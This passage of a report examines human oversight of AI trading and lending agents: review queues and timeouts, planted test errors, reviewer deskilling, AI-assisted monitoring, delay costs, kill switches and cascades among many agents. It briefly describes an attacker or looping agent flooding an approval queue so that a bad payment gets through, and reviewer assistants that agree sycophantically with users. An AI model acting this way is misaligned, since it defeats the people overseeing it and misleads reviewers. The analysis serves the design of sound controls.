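Reviewers also need time, and a firm can run out of it suddenly. Suppose one reviewer works eight hours a day and takes six minutes per case on average, which gives a capacity of 80 cases a day. Let *ρ* be the share of that capacity in use. In the standard single-queue model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, the average wait before a review begins is

6 minutes × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

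| Cases per day | Share of capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 70 | 87.5% | 42 minutes |
| 78 | 97.5% | 3.9 hours |
| 80 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Eight extra cases a day lengthen the wait from 42 minutes to almost four hours. A busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a cluster of cases or a single case that takes half an hour, so the next cluster arrives before the backlog has cleared.

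The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer reviews every case in order of arrival and that unfinished work carries over to the next morning. The figures are long-run averages, and at 78 cases a day the queue would take months to settle at its average. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long.

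Real escalations are likely to come in bunches, which makes the waits longer. If a fall in the market triggers 20 escalations at once, the last one waits 114 minutes even if the reviewer has nothing else to do.

Reviewers also have a strong reason to hurry. At 78 cases a day, cutting the average review from six minutes to five reduces the average wait from almost four hours to 22 minutes. A reviewer who takes seven minutes per case cannot keep up with even 70 cases a day, because the work would take 490 minutes and the working day has 480. A manager's complaints about the queue can therefore be enough to make reviews superficial, even if nobody at the firm decides that they should be.

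Hiring more reviewers is more reliable. If two reviewers share the 78 cases and each takes the next one in line, cases wait about two minutes on average. The firm could instead narrow its escalation triggers, but that could let more errors through.

### When nobody answers in time

A reviewer may be asleep, in a meeting or several hours behind, so the firm has to decide in advance whether to cancel, hold or execute an unanswered request. The best choice depends on which kind of delay does more harm.

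| Action | Reasonable default | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | Cancel after a set time | A missed gain |
| Paying a supplier | Hold, and alert a second person | A late fee or an interrupted service |
| Refusing a loan | Hold, and tell the applicant about the delay | Uncertainty for the applicant |
| Selling shares in a falling market | Alert a second person, then sell up to a fixed cap | A mistaken sale if the price feed is wrong |

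Executing expired cases by default removes the protection of human review when the reviewer is busiest. Suppose the firm sets a one-hour timeout for the reviewer with 78 cases a day. Under the same assumptions, except that expired cases now leave the queue, about 7% expire before the reviewer opens them. If the default is to execute, the agent carries out five or six unreviewed actions a day that exceed its authority. At 100 cases a day, at least 20 must expire, because the reviewer can handle only 80. An attacker, or an agent stuck in a loop, could get a bad payment through by flooding the queue with harmless ones.

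Cancelling an order is safer than holding it, but the agent may then submit the same order again. The gate should recognise the repeat and leave it in its original place in the queue. Holding causes less visible problems, because the order keeps its reservation against the fund's position limit and can block other orders for hours. The manager who finally approves it may also be looking at an old price.

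The exception for sales follows from the argument for looser limits on orders that reduce risk, and it needs the same safeguards. If a trade executes when the person doesn't respond, that person can intervene but no longer approves the decision, so the firm should record the trade as autonomous.

### Approval rates and planted errors

The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. A high approval rate is a reason to look closer, but it proves little by itself. Suppose 1% of an agent's escalated proposals are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of those and refuses no sound ones. The reviewer approves 99.4% of cases and has a 55% chance of approving 100 in a row. The chance of approving 1,000 in a row is about 0.2%, so a perfect record over 1,000 cases is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping.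 The owner of *AllPath* approved 53 of 57 changes requested by chat, which doesn't show whether the owner reviewed them carefully.

Planted errors are more informative. The firm occasionally inserts a proposal it knows is wrong, such as an invoice with an altered account number, and records whether the reviewer refuses it. The gate must block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. One planted case per working day gives about 20 a month. If the reviewer catches 12 of them, the best estimate of *r* is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The firm would need several months of results to compare two reviewers fairly.

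Planted errors may also improve attention by making errors less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for targets in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans partly for this reason. Reading an invoice is a different task from scanning an image, so the effect may not be the same size.

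Test cases use up reviewers' time too. For the reviewer with 78 cases a day, one more each day would double the average wait to almost eight hours. Staff may also resent the tests if the firm uses them mainly to punish people. EthicAI recommends also judging oversight by what eventually happens to customers and counterparties, which shows errors that nobody thought to plant. However, those results come late, and the firm never sees how a refused loan would have turned out.

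### Hiding the agent's recommendation

In critical uses, EthicAI calls for reviewers to form their own assessment before they see the AI's recommendation. A loan officer could read an application and write down a decision and an interest rate before seeing the agent's. If the two differ, the officer has to explain the final choice. For a share order, the manager could first state how much of the company the fund should hold.

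*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, supports this with a 199-person experiment on a task about healthy meals. People relied less on the AI's wrong suggestions when designs prompted them to think, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's, than when they only showed an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A firm that chooses its review screen by staff preference may therefore end up with a less effective one.

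The method also takes longer. If an independent assessment adds one minute to a six-minute review, the reviewer with 70 cases a day can no longer keep up. The method is probably best kept for large loans, refusals and other cases where the reviewer has enough information to form their own view. For a routine invoice, comparing the account number with the supplier's record is quicker and more likely to find the error.

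### Two reviewers

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 16%. The Financial Stability Board's draft lists dual authorisation as a possible control on agents' transactions above a certain value.

Reviewers' mistakes are often correlated. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them almost $900 million of its own money. The three people who approved the payment all believed that one setting on the payment screen would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but the software required three settings. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have made the same mistake.

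A second reviewer helps most when they use different evidence from the first. One person could check whether the firm owes the money, and the other could call the supplier on a known number to confirm the bank account. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision before making their own, or they may assume that the first has already done the checking.

Requiring two approvals also doubles the workload. If two reviewers must both approve each of the 78 cases, one after the other, a case waits almost eight hours on average, compared with two minutes if they divide the cases between them. Dual approval therefore makes sense mainly for a small number of large or irreversible actions.

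### Reviewers who lose practice

When an agent handles the ordinary cases, people also lose the work that taught them to judge those cases. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a credit analyst who has not made lending decisions for years and can no longer properly check an agent's. The analyst sees only unusual applications and gradually forgets what a normal one looks like.

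Medicine offers some of the first evidence from real work with AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland where experienced doctors began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The drop appeared within a few months. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

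De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring reviewers' competence before the agent takes over, then running regular exercises on realistic cases and requiring a minimum amount of practice and periodic recertification. They have no field data on whether this works. EthicAI suggests "AI-off" drills, in which staff run a critical process without the system. It also warns that if many banks rely on the same providers, their staff could lose the same skills at the same time and all struggle when a provider fails.

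Some of this practice can come from real work. The gate could send each reviewer ten randomly chosen ordinary cases a day to decide without seeing the agent's answer, and the firm could also use the results to check the agent. At six minutes each, these cases would take an hour and leave room for 70 escalations within the reviewer's daily capacity of 80 cases, so the firm would have to hire more reviewers. That would reduce the savings from using the agent, which is probably why firms will be tempted to skip this practice.

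### AI help for reviewers

One reason to give reviewers AI assistance is that no person can follow every step of many agents in real time. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the risk, raised in the draft, that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. The draft therefore includes AI-in-the-loop monitoring, in which software watches the agents and alerts people to unusual behaviour.

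One of its case studies describes a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes detection rules, and analysts approve every new rule before the bank uses it. The system has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The analysts can keep up because they review rules rather than transactions, which are far more numerous. They can also test a rule on past transactions before approving it. The case study does not report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected, so it is unclear how much their review contributed.

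The strongest evidence for AI triage again comes from medicine. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström and colleagues, 2025), AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. This detected 29% more cancers than the usual two readings, with 44% less reading work and a similar rate of false alarms. The radiologists were still reading scans every day, and later tests could confirm whether a suspicious area was cancer, which is much stronger feedback than a reviewer of share orders gets.

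However, the reviewer's AI assistant may make the same mistakes as the agent, as second models often do, and a reviewer who sees two systems agree may become more confident in a wrong answer. EthicAI also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. For example, a manager who asks "This order looks fine, doesn't it?" may get a fluent list of reasons that the order is fine.

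An assistant is less likely to do this if it looks for specific discrepancies and does not recommend a decision. For the $20,000 invoice, it could show that the supplier's account number changed three days ago and that no one has confirmed the change by telephone. For the $800,000 order, it could show the agent's stated reason beside the company's latest announcement and compare the two. The firm can test the assistant with the same planted errors by giving it to half the reviewers and the ordinary screen to the other half. If the reviewers with the assistant finish faster but catch no more errors, the firm can handle more cases, but it has no evidence for raising the agent's limit.

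## What waiting for a person costs in speed and market efficiency

Even a good reviewer takes minutes, and prices keep moving in the meantime. The cost of waiting depends mainly on how quickly the agent's decision goes out of date, which can happen within microseconds for a market maker but may take days for a lender.

### From microseconds to days

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) collects typical reaction times for several kinds of trading. High-frequency traders, whose computers profit from very brief price differences, react in under 0.0001 seconds, and other algorithmic traders in under 0.1 seconds. A blink takes about 0.4 seconds, so no person can approve these actions one by one at these speeds.

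| Activity | Rough time scale | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Market making | Microseconds | No |
| Splitting a large order into small ones | Milliseconds to seconds | Only the parent order |
| Trading within the day | Seconds to minutes | Only a few large orders |
| Changing a portfolio | Hours | Yes, for most orders |
| Lending | Days | Yes, if the lender has enough staff |

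Agents built on language models are far too slow for the top of this table. TradingAgents, a popular open-source framework in which several agents debate each trade, took more than 240 seconds per decision in Wang and Saxena's test, even in its fastest configuration. That is already too slow to compete on speed, and a five-minute review only about doubles the delay.

A firm can still use such an agent in a fast market if it divides the work. *Agentic Trading* describes designs in which a fast policy makes the routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower reasoning system. Similarly, a language model could propose new settings for a fast trading program every few hours. A person would approve the settings, and the program would trade without waiting for approval of each order.

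Gong expects medium autonomy for trading agents with narrow mandates, but low to medium autonomy in portfolio management, where managers have a legal duty to their clients and most decisions need explicit human approval. Gong also predicts that agents will bring larger gains in analysis than in real-time trading. If so, waiting for approval would do the least harm where agents are most useful, but nobody has tested this prediction.

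### The typical price move during a wait

A standard formula estimates how far a share price is likely to move while an order waits:

typical move = σ√*t*

Here σ is the share's annual volatility and *t* is the wait as a fraction of a trading year. A year of 252 trading days of 6.5 hours has 1,638 trading hours. For a share with 20% volatility, the typical move in one hour is 20% × √(1 ÷ 1,638), or about 0.49%, which is 49 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

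| Wait | Typical move, in basis points | On a $1 million order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8 | $82 |
| 30 seconds | 4.5 | $450 |
| 5 minutes | 14 | $1,430 |
| 1 hour | 49 | $4,940 |

A "typical" move is one standard deviation. If price changes follow a bell curve, the price ends up within this distance of where it started about two thirds of the time. Upward and downward moves partly cancel, so a wait four times as long only doubles the typical move. Cutting a review from five minutes to 30 seconds reduces the wait by 90% but the typical move by only about two thirds.

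The formula assumes steady volatility and no sudden jumps. Real prices move more around the market open and after news, and very large moves are more common than a bell curve implies.

A firm can use the same calculation to decide how long an approval should stay valid. This share typically moves 20 basis points in ten minutes, so a tolerance of 1% will rarely cancel an approval. A share three times as volatile typically moves about 60 basis points in that time, and the same tolerance would send many approved orders back to the manager.

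### When the risk becomes a cost

The figures in the table are risks, not average losses. If the price is as likely to fall as to rise during the wait, the firm's gains and losses across orders average to zero. A $1,430 move is also less than a thousandth of a percent of the $200 million portfolio.

Waiting has an expected cost when the agent knows something that other investors are about to find out. Suppose the agent reads a company report early and expects the share to rise by 20 basis points, a gain of $2,000 on a $1 million purchase. As others read the report, the price rises and the remaining gain shrinks. The table shows the average loss from waiting, depending on how quickly the gain disappears.

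| Time for half of the gain to disappear | 30-second wait | 5-minute wait | 1-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $590 | $1,940 | $2,000 |
| 1 hour | $12 | $110 | $1,000 |
| 1 trading week | Under $1 | $4 | $42 |

These amounts are the delay cost *d* in the rule for when to escalate. Suppose a mistaken $1 million order costs the firm $80,000, reviewers catch 60% of mistakes, and each review costs $10 and takes five minutes. For the signal that halves in a week, review is worthwhile if more than about 0.03% of orders are mistaken. The break-even rate rises to 0.25% for the signal that halves in an hour and to about 4% for the one that halves in a minute. Reviewing each order makes little sense for the fastest signal, because an agent that made such large mistakes in 4% of its orders should not be trading.

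Delays of even a few milliseconds raise trading costs for some execution programs. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) found that a five-millisecond delay raised the cost for an aggressive program, which accepts prices already on offer, from 0.087 to 0.296 ticks per contract (a tick is the smallest possible price step). The cost for a passive program rose from 0.097 to 0.150 ticks. Both still traded the same quantities. Losses cannot keep growing at this rate, because a five-minute wait would then cost the aggressive program more than 12,000 ticks per contract. They must level off once the information behind the trade has lost its value.

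Delay can also leave orders unfilled. In a stress test in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), high latency reduced the share of orders filled to about 61%. A backtest that assumes instant trading hides this problem. In the same study's five-year historical test, the return fell from 96.5% under ideal execution to 13.6% with realistic execution and risk controls, although delay explains only part of that gap.

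*AllPath* shows how hard it is to measure the cost of human approval from a few trades. Besides the Micron sale below its trigger price, the agent recorded a purchase at $1,034 under a rule to buy below $1,030. But if Micron is three times as volatile as the example share, it typically moves about 1.5% in an hour, so chance could easily explain why both prices were worse than the rules required.

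A firm can collect better evidence by recording the price when the agent proposes each order and again when the order executes. To detect an average cost of one basis point, it needs about 800 orders if the waits last five minutes, or about 9,400 if they last an hour.

### Stale quotes and adverse selection

A market maker has much more to lose from waiting, because other traders can profit directly from its delay. Suppose it offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. The fair price is $100, so the market maker earns 1 cent per share from ordinary investors. Then related prices jump, and the share is now worth $100.05, which makes the offer to sell at $100.01 a stale quote. If a fast trader buys all 1,000 shares before the market maker cancels the offer, which researchers call sniping, the market maker loses 4 cents per share, or $40.

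Sniping is a form of adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are those for whom it is too generous. In older theories, those people have private information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that the problem persists even when everyone sees the news at the same moment, because the exchange processes messages one at a time and somebody is always first.

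Suppose prices jump by 5 cents from time to time, and ordinary investors trade 2,000 shares with the market maker between jumps. A fast market maker that cancels its quotes in time for half of the jumps earns $20 from investors and loses an average of $20 per jump, so it breaks even. If a person had to approve each cancellation, the snipers would win every time and the market maker would lose $40 per jump. To break even, it would have to widen its spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, from 2 cents to about 3.3 cents.

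Competitors might still offer the 2-cent spread. Ordinary investors would then trade with them, and only snipers would trade with the slow market maker, which would do better to withdraw. If many market makers withdrew or widened their spreads, investors would pay more and large orders would move prices further. Budish and colleagues add that sniping leads market makers to offer fewer shares, because their losses to snipers grow in proportion to the number of shares they offer, but few ordinary investors want to buy a large amount.

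Price discovery, the process by which prices absorb new information, would be harmed less if only one firm had to wait for a person. Faster traders would quickly trade against its stale quotes, correcting the price at the firm's expense. If every market maker had to wait, displayed prices would lag behind the news throughout the market.

The firm could let the agent cancel quotes freely, since cancelling only removes an offer, and require approval only for new ones. But 30 seconds after the agent proposes a quote, the fair price of a $100 share has typically moved by 4.5 cents, more than twice the spread, so the quote would often be stale when it reached the exchange. The firm therefore could not run a workable market-making business if a person had to approve each quote.

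Delays of several days can cause a similar problem in lending. Borrowers with good credit can accept a faster lender's offer, while those other lenders have refused will wait. A slow lender may therefore end up with riskier borrowers even if its reviewers judge every file correctly.

### What speed is worth

Budish and colleagues compared a futures contract in Chicago with a fund in New York, both of which track the S&P 500 share index. The two prices moved almost perfectly together over a minute but almost independently over a millisecond. Whenever one moved first, the fastest trader could buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. Such opportunities arose about a thousand times a day and were worth roughly $75 million a year.

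Between 2005 and 2011, competition shortened the median trading opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded stayed about the same. Spread Networks spent an estimated $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for messages between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. Budish and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, since all the firms would be better off if none invested in speed, but each gains by being faster than the others.

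Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured such races on the London Stock Exchange. They obtained every message that traders sent to the exchange about shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data omit, so the researchers could see who lost each race.

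A typical share in the FTSE 100 index of the largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. By comparison, *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites an average delay of about 1,128 microseconds on the combined US price feed in 2015 and 2016. That feed has since become faster.

The races made up about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Each was worth only about £2 on average, but together they acted like a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They put the total at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. This is an extrapolation from London and excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

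On a $1 million order, the tax comes to about $50, less than the typical price move in one second, so an investor who holds shares for months has little reason to join the race. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both popular views, that such races are a "myth" and that the market is "rigged". The cost is too small for households to worry about, but it matters to large investors, and the races earn billions for a few firms.

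Trading costs fell when computers replaced people on trading floors, and defenders of fast trading can point to this. But most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) also cites research on a Swedish exchange that sold faster connections. The buyers were mainly market makers, and market quality improved, presumably because they could cancel stale quotes sooner.

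These findings fit the view that much of the race is wasteful. Replacing a person who needs seconds or minutes with a program that needs milliseconds gives investors better prices. Saving another five microseconds mostly decides which firm collects the profit. A rule that slowed every trader's agents by a few milliseconds would probably do little harm, but requiring a person to approve each market-making quote would undo much of the improvement in prices.

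Slow market makers can survive to some extent. In London, firms outside the top six supplied about 58% of the liquidity that traders took in races. These firms presumably also updated their quotes by computer, so their survival does not show that a market maker could wait for a person.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, then execute them together at a single price. If the interval is τ seconds, an advantage of δ seconds is worth δ ÷ τ as much as before, so with one auction per second, being a millisecond faster is worth a thousandth as much. Traders who see the same news then have to compete by offering better prices.

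The 2013 draft suggested an auction every second. The published version shortened the interval to a tenth of a second, as Romero (2015) notes in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model in which the best interval for a typical S&P 500 share is a few seconds. None of these intervals gives a person time to review an order.

Earlier researchers proposed as few as three auctions a day, which would leave hours for approval. Budish and colleagues worry that such a large change would have unintended consequences, for example in derivatives markets. A firm can get some of the benefit without changing the market by sending escalated orders to an exchange's closing auction. Any order approved before the deadline gets the same closing price, so the manager has no reason to hurry. The price can still move before the close, though, and the agent's signal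 may fade.

Some exchanges have instead tried speed bumps, which briefly delay incoming orders. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Certain larger orders that offer shares to others were exempt, so market makers could cancel them without delay. Two studies reached different conclusions about the effects:

| | Chen and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
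|---|---|---|
| Data | Public trading data | Regulatory data that identify trading desks |
| Trading costs across Canada | Higher, because market makers on other exchanges widened their spreads | No material change |
| Main effect on Alpha | Fast market makers earned more | Average trade grew from 150 to 260 shares |

*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) attributes the higher costs to how fast market makers responded to large orders. An institution often sends parts of an order to several exchanges at once. Fast market makers on Alpha saw the trades elsewhere and cancelled their offers before the delayed part arrived. Anderson and colleagues could identify small investors' orders more reliably and found that Alpha had not drawn those orders away from the main exchanges. Alpha also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect harder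 to isolate. According to TSX, Alpha has since replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay.

Evidence from the betting exchange Betfair is more favourable. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that longer delays there led to narrower spreads, more bets on offer and higher volume. Sports bets differ from shares, but the delay works in a similar way, by giving people who have posted odds more time to react to news.

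None of these results supports making an agent wait for human approval in a fast market. A speed bump helps market makers by slowing the traders who might snipe them, whereas human approval slows the firm that has to wait but not its competitors.

### Control without a wait for each order

A firm can move the human decision to a time when waiting does less harm, but each way of doing so takes some control away from the person.

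| Design | What the person decides | What the person can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a strategy in advance | The trading rule, its size and its expiry | Refuse a particular trade the rule allows |
| Approve a daily budget | The total and the permitted shares | Choose individual trades or their timing |
| Staged execution | Whether to complete an order | Stop the first part |
| Smaller automatic limits in volatile markets | The formula, beforehand | Decide how to respond to this particular turmoil |
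| Review after the fact | Whether to reverse a trade or change the limits | Prevent the mistake |

Advance approval works best when the strategy is specific, because approving a vague one such as "buy good companies when they are cheap" would leave almost every decision to the agent. An example file in *AllPath* has rules to buy $8,000 of Nvidia shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205, to sell everything below $170, and to sell 30% once the gain exceeds 40%. A person can take a day to consider these rules, and with automatic execution the program can then act on them without waiting. Each rule works only once until the owner resets it, which prevents the program from repeating a bad trade.

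The owner may not be watching when a rule applies. Once, *AllPath*'s broker returned a success message without an order number, so the system recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened. The owner found out only by reading the trading journal. Another time, a software failure prevented the system from closing an option position for two and a half hours after it had sold the related shares. A person approving each order might have noticed either problem sooner. An advance approval should therefore lapse if orders fail or the price data are out of date.

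For a market maker, the approved strategy could set limits on the minimum spread, maximum position and maximum loss. The program could then update thousands of quotes within those limits, and the language model would need new approval to change the limits.

A *daily budget* gives the agent more freedom. At 9:00 the portfolio manager might allow it to buy up to $3 million of European bank shares that day, with at most $500,000 in any one bank. The manager reviews one plan instead of a dozen orders, but important news may arrive after the approval. If bank shares move by more than 3%, the firm could suspend the budget until the manager reviews the plan again.

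*Staged execution* sends part of an order immediately and the rest after approval. Buying $500,000 of a $1 million order at once halves both the price risk and the expected loss from a fading signal. However, if the manager refuses the order, the firm already owns shares it does not want. Suppose managers refuse one order in ten, and buying and selling back the first half costs $1,000. Staging then costs an average of $100 per order. With a five-minute review, it reduces the expected loss from the fading signal by about $970 if half of the gain disappears within a minute, but by only $56 if that takes an hour. The gate must also count both parts as one order.

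When limits are lowered in volatile markets, more orders go to human reviewers just when waiting is riskiest. If volatility doubles to 40%, the typical price move during a five-minute wait doubles to 29 basis points. A reviewer would have to answer within 75 seconds to bring that move back to 14 basis points. The gate could instead reduce the order automatically, for example from $450,000 to $225,000, and send it without review. This keeps the agent trading and limits the loss, but it also shrinks sound purchases when prices may be unusually attractive. As with the ordinary limits, the limits on sales that reduce risk should be higher.

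Reviewing orders after the fact avoids delaying sound ones. If one in 100 orders is a mistake, requiring approval in advance delays all 100, while an end-of-day review delays none but leaves the mistaken position open for hours. Over a full day, a $1 million position in the example share typically gains or loses about $12,600, and selling it costs extra. The review also needs a deadline, since *AllPath*'s owner took up to 17 days to remove rules the agent had added.

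This approach suits small trades in shares that are easy to sell, but not a payment that the bank cannot recall or a loan refusal that makes the applicant lose a house before anyone reviews the decision.

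## Kill switches, trading halts and many agents in one market

An end-of-day review can correct a few bad trades, but a firm sometimes has to stop an agent at once. A kill switch stops one firm's agent, and a trading halt stops trading for everyone in a market. Both are harder to use well when many firms run similar agents.

### Orders, access and positions

To stop a trading agent, a firm has to cancel its open orders, withdraw its access to the market, and decide what to do with the positions it has built up. The kill switch that FIA recommends for brokers handles the first two steps by cancelling every open order and disabling a platform's ability to trade. An exchange can also provide the switch, which helps if the broker's systems have failed.

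To stop an agent, the gate should first refuse new orders, then cancel the old ones through a separate login, and then check with the broker for any trades made in the meantime. If the firm cancels the orders while the agent can still trade, the agent may send them again. The separate login is needed because orders stay in the market if the firm first withdraws the only login that can cancel them. The stop must also apply to any sub-agents and to any execution program that is still splitting up the agent's earlier orders.

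A kill switch that cancels all of an agent's open orders also cancels those meant to limit losses, such as an order left with the broker to sell a holding if its price falls below $90. If the agent's own software was monitoring the price instead, that protection ends when the software stops.

*Agentic Trading* notes that research papers often mention kill switches but rarely specify them in enough detail for others to reproduce them. None of the academic trading agents that Wang and Saxena examined had a rule for closing positions automatically after heavy losses.

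### Stopping an agent halfway through a hedge

Suppose a broker's agent buys $10 million of shares from a client. The agent then starts selling $10 million of index futures, so that gains on the futures would offset losses on the shares if the market fell. Someone then presses the kill switch. The table shows the result if the market falls 3%, assuming the shares move with the index.

| Futures sold before the stop | Unprotected shares | Loss |
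|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $300,000 |
| $4 million | $6 million | $180,000 |
| $10 million | None | About zero |

The broker never chose to bet $6 million on the market, but a stop after $4 million of futures leaves it with that bet.

A complete hedge can also become too small when prices move. Suppose another agent has sold options that let clients buy 100,000 shares at a fixed price, and holds 50,000 shares as a hedge. If the share price rises by $10, the options become more sensitive to it, and the hedge might need 80,000 shares. With the agent switched off, the hedge stays 30,000 shares too small, and each further $1 rise costs the broker about $30,000.

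Closing every position immediately avoids this but can be expensive. The broker would have to sell $10 million of shares at whatever price buyers offer, even if the fault that triggered the sale had nothing to do with those shares. *MI9* (2025), a framework for controlling agents while they run, warns that an abrupt stop can leave positions unhedged. It adds that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a whole trading desk.

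The agent's certificate should therefore include a wind-down plan that states which positions to hold, hedge or close, who will do this, and which login they will use. A simple fixed program could maintain the hedges while the agent is off, provided the program has its own limits.

### Full and graduated stops

ARIA, the Santander AI Lab design, restricts a faulty agent in steps. The firm first monitors it more closely, then lowers its authority, then moves it to a sandbox, and finally shuts it down in a controlled way. At the second step, the agent that manages the $200 million share portfolio might be allowed only orders of up to $50,000, plus sales that reduce risk. In the sandbox it could still propose orders, but none would reach the market. *MI9* similarly reserves emergency termination for critical violations that milder steps have failed to contain.

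A graduated stop gives people time to take over the positions, and a false alarm costs less than it would with an immediate full stop. But it works only if the firm can afford the losses that build up in the meantime. Knight Capital lost about $10 million per minute in 2012, so three milder steps of two minutes each would have cost it roughly $60 million. A graduated stop also leaves some authority with an agent that an attacker may control.

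The choice should depend on the fault. If an agent is sending orders in a loop or someone has stolen its key, the firm should cut off all access immediately and let the fixed program manage the hedges. If the agent's decisions are slowly drifting, lowering its limits is usually enough. The person operating the switch may not know which fault is occurring, so the firm should make the full stop safe enough to use when that person is unsure.

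AIUC recommends that firms test whether staff can pause an agent, restrict it, revoke its access or move it to a safe state. The most useful test would interrupt a simulated agent halfway through a hedge, because stopping an agent that has no open positions is easy.

### When every component passes its check

To use a kill switch, someone must identify the agent at fault, but a harmful result can arise without any agent breaking a rule. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state as a proposition that some systems break a collective rule even though every component passes its own check on every decision.

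They prove it with an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin credit files, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each component lowers an applicant's score to allow for the uncertainty:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − *λ* × uncertainty

Here *λ* sets how cautious the component is. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and the component approves scores of at least 0.40. Two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60. The first has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.45 and gets the loan. The second has a thin file and an uncertainty of 0.65, so scores 0.275 and does not get the loan.

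The local check tests only whether applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision, and every component passes it. The lender can still break the collective rule, which limits the difference between the groups' approval rates, because the thin-file group's scores are systematically lower.

The proof is correct but limited in scope. A single component with this formula would produce the same disparity, so several agents are not needed. The local check fails because it tests consistency, while the collective rule concerns outcomes. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the example as one of shared signals and uneven data quality, not as a general proof about interacting agents.

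Their simulation has 200 interacting components that adjust their caution in response to the same losses. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any local violations. When a monitor tracked the gap and reduced the authority of some components, the gap stayed at 5.2 points. However, the simulation was set up so that caution rose over time, and the monitor could see the true gap without delay. The results demonstrate a mechanism but give little indication of how large the effect would be at a real bank.

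### One hundred agents sell the same share

The agents in a market belong to different firms, so no single firm can calculate their combined effect. Suppose 100 firms each have an agent that holds $500,000 of the same share and sells it all if the price falls 2% in a day. Buyers will take another $10 million of the share for every 1% the price falls, so one agent's sale lowers the price by only 0.05%.

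One morning, ordinary selling pushes the price down 2%. All 100 agents then sell $500,000 each, $50 million in total, and the price falls another 5%. Each sale passed its agent's gate, was within the agent's limit and reduced its firm's risk.

Most of the damage comes from the agents sharing the same threshold. If their thresholds were 0.1 percentage points apart, at 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% and so on, the first agent's sale would take the fall to 2.05%, short of the next threshold, and the chain would stop. If the thresholds were only 0.04 points apart, each sale would trigger the next until all 100 agents had sold. The chain continues whenever one sale moves the price at least as far as the gap between thresholds.

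Spacing out the thresholds also stops working when buyers leave. If half the buyers withdraw, each sale moves the price by 0.1%, so thresholds 0.1 points apart no longer stop one sale from triggering the next.

Escalation might not help. If the 2% fall sent every sale to a person for approval, 100 portfolio managers would each receive a sensible request at the same moment, and none would know about the other 99. Managers responsible for several agents would also have a queue of requests to review. If the firms all used the same one-hour timeout and sold by default when nobody answered, the unanswered requests would cause a second wave of sales an hour later.

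### The crash of May 2010

Something similar happened with conventional programs on 6 May 2010. US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, published a joint reconstruction that September.

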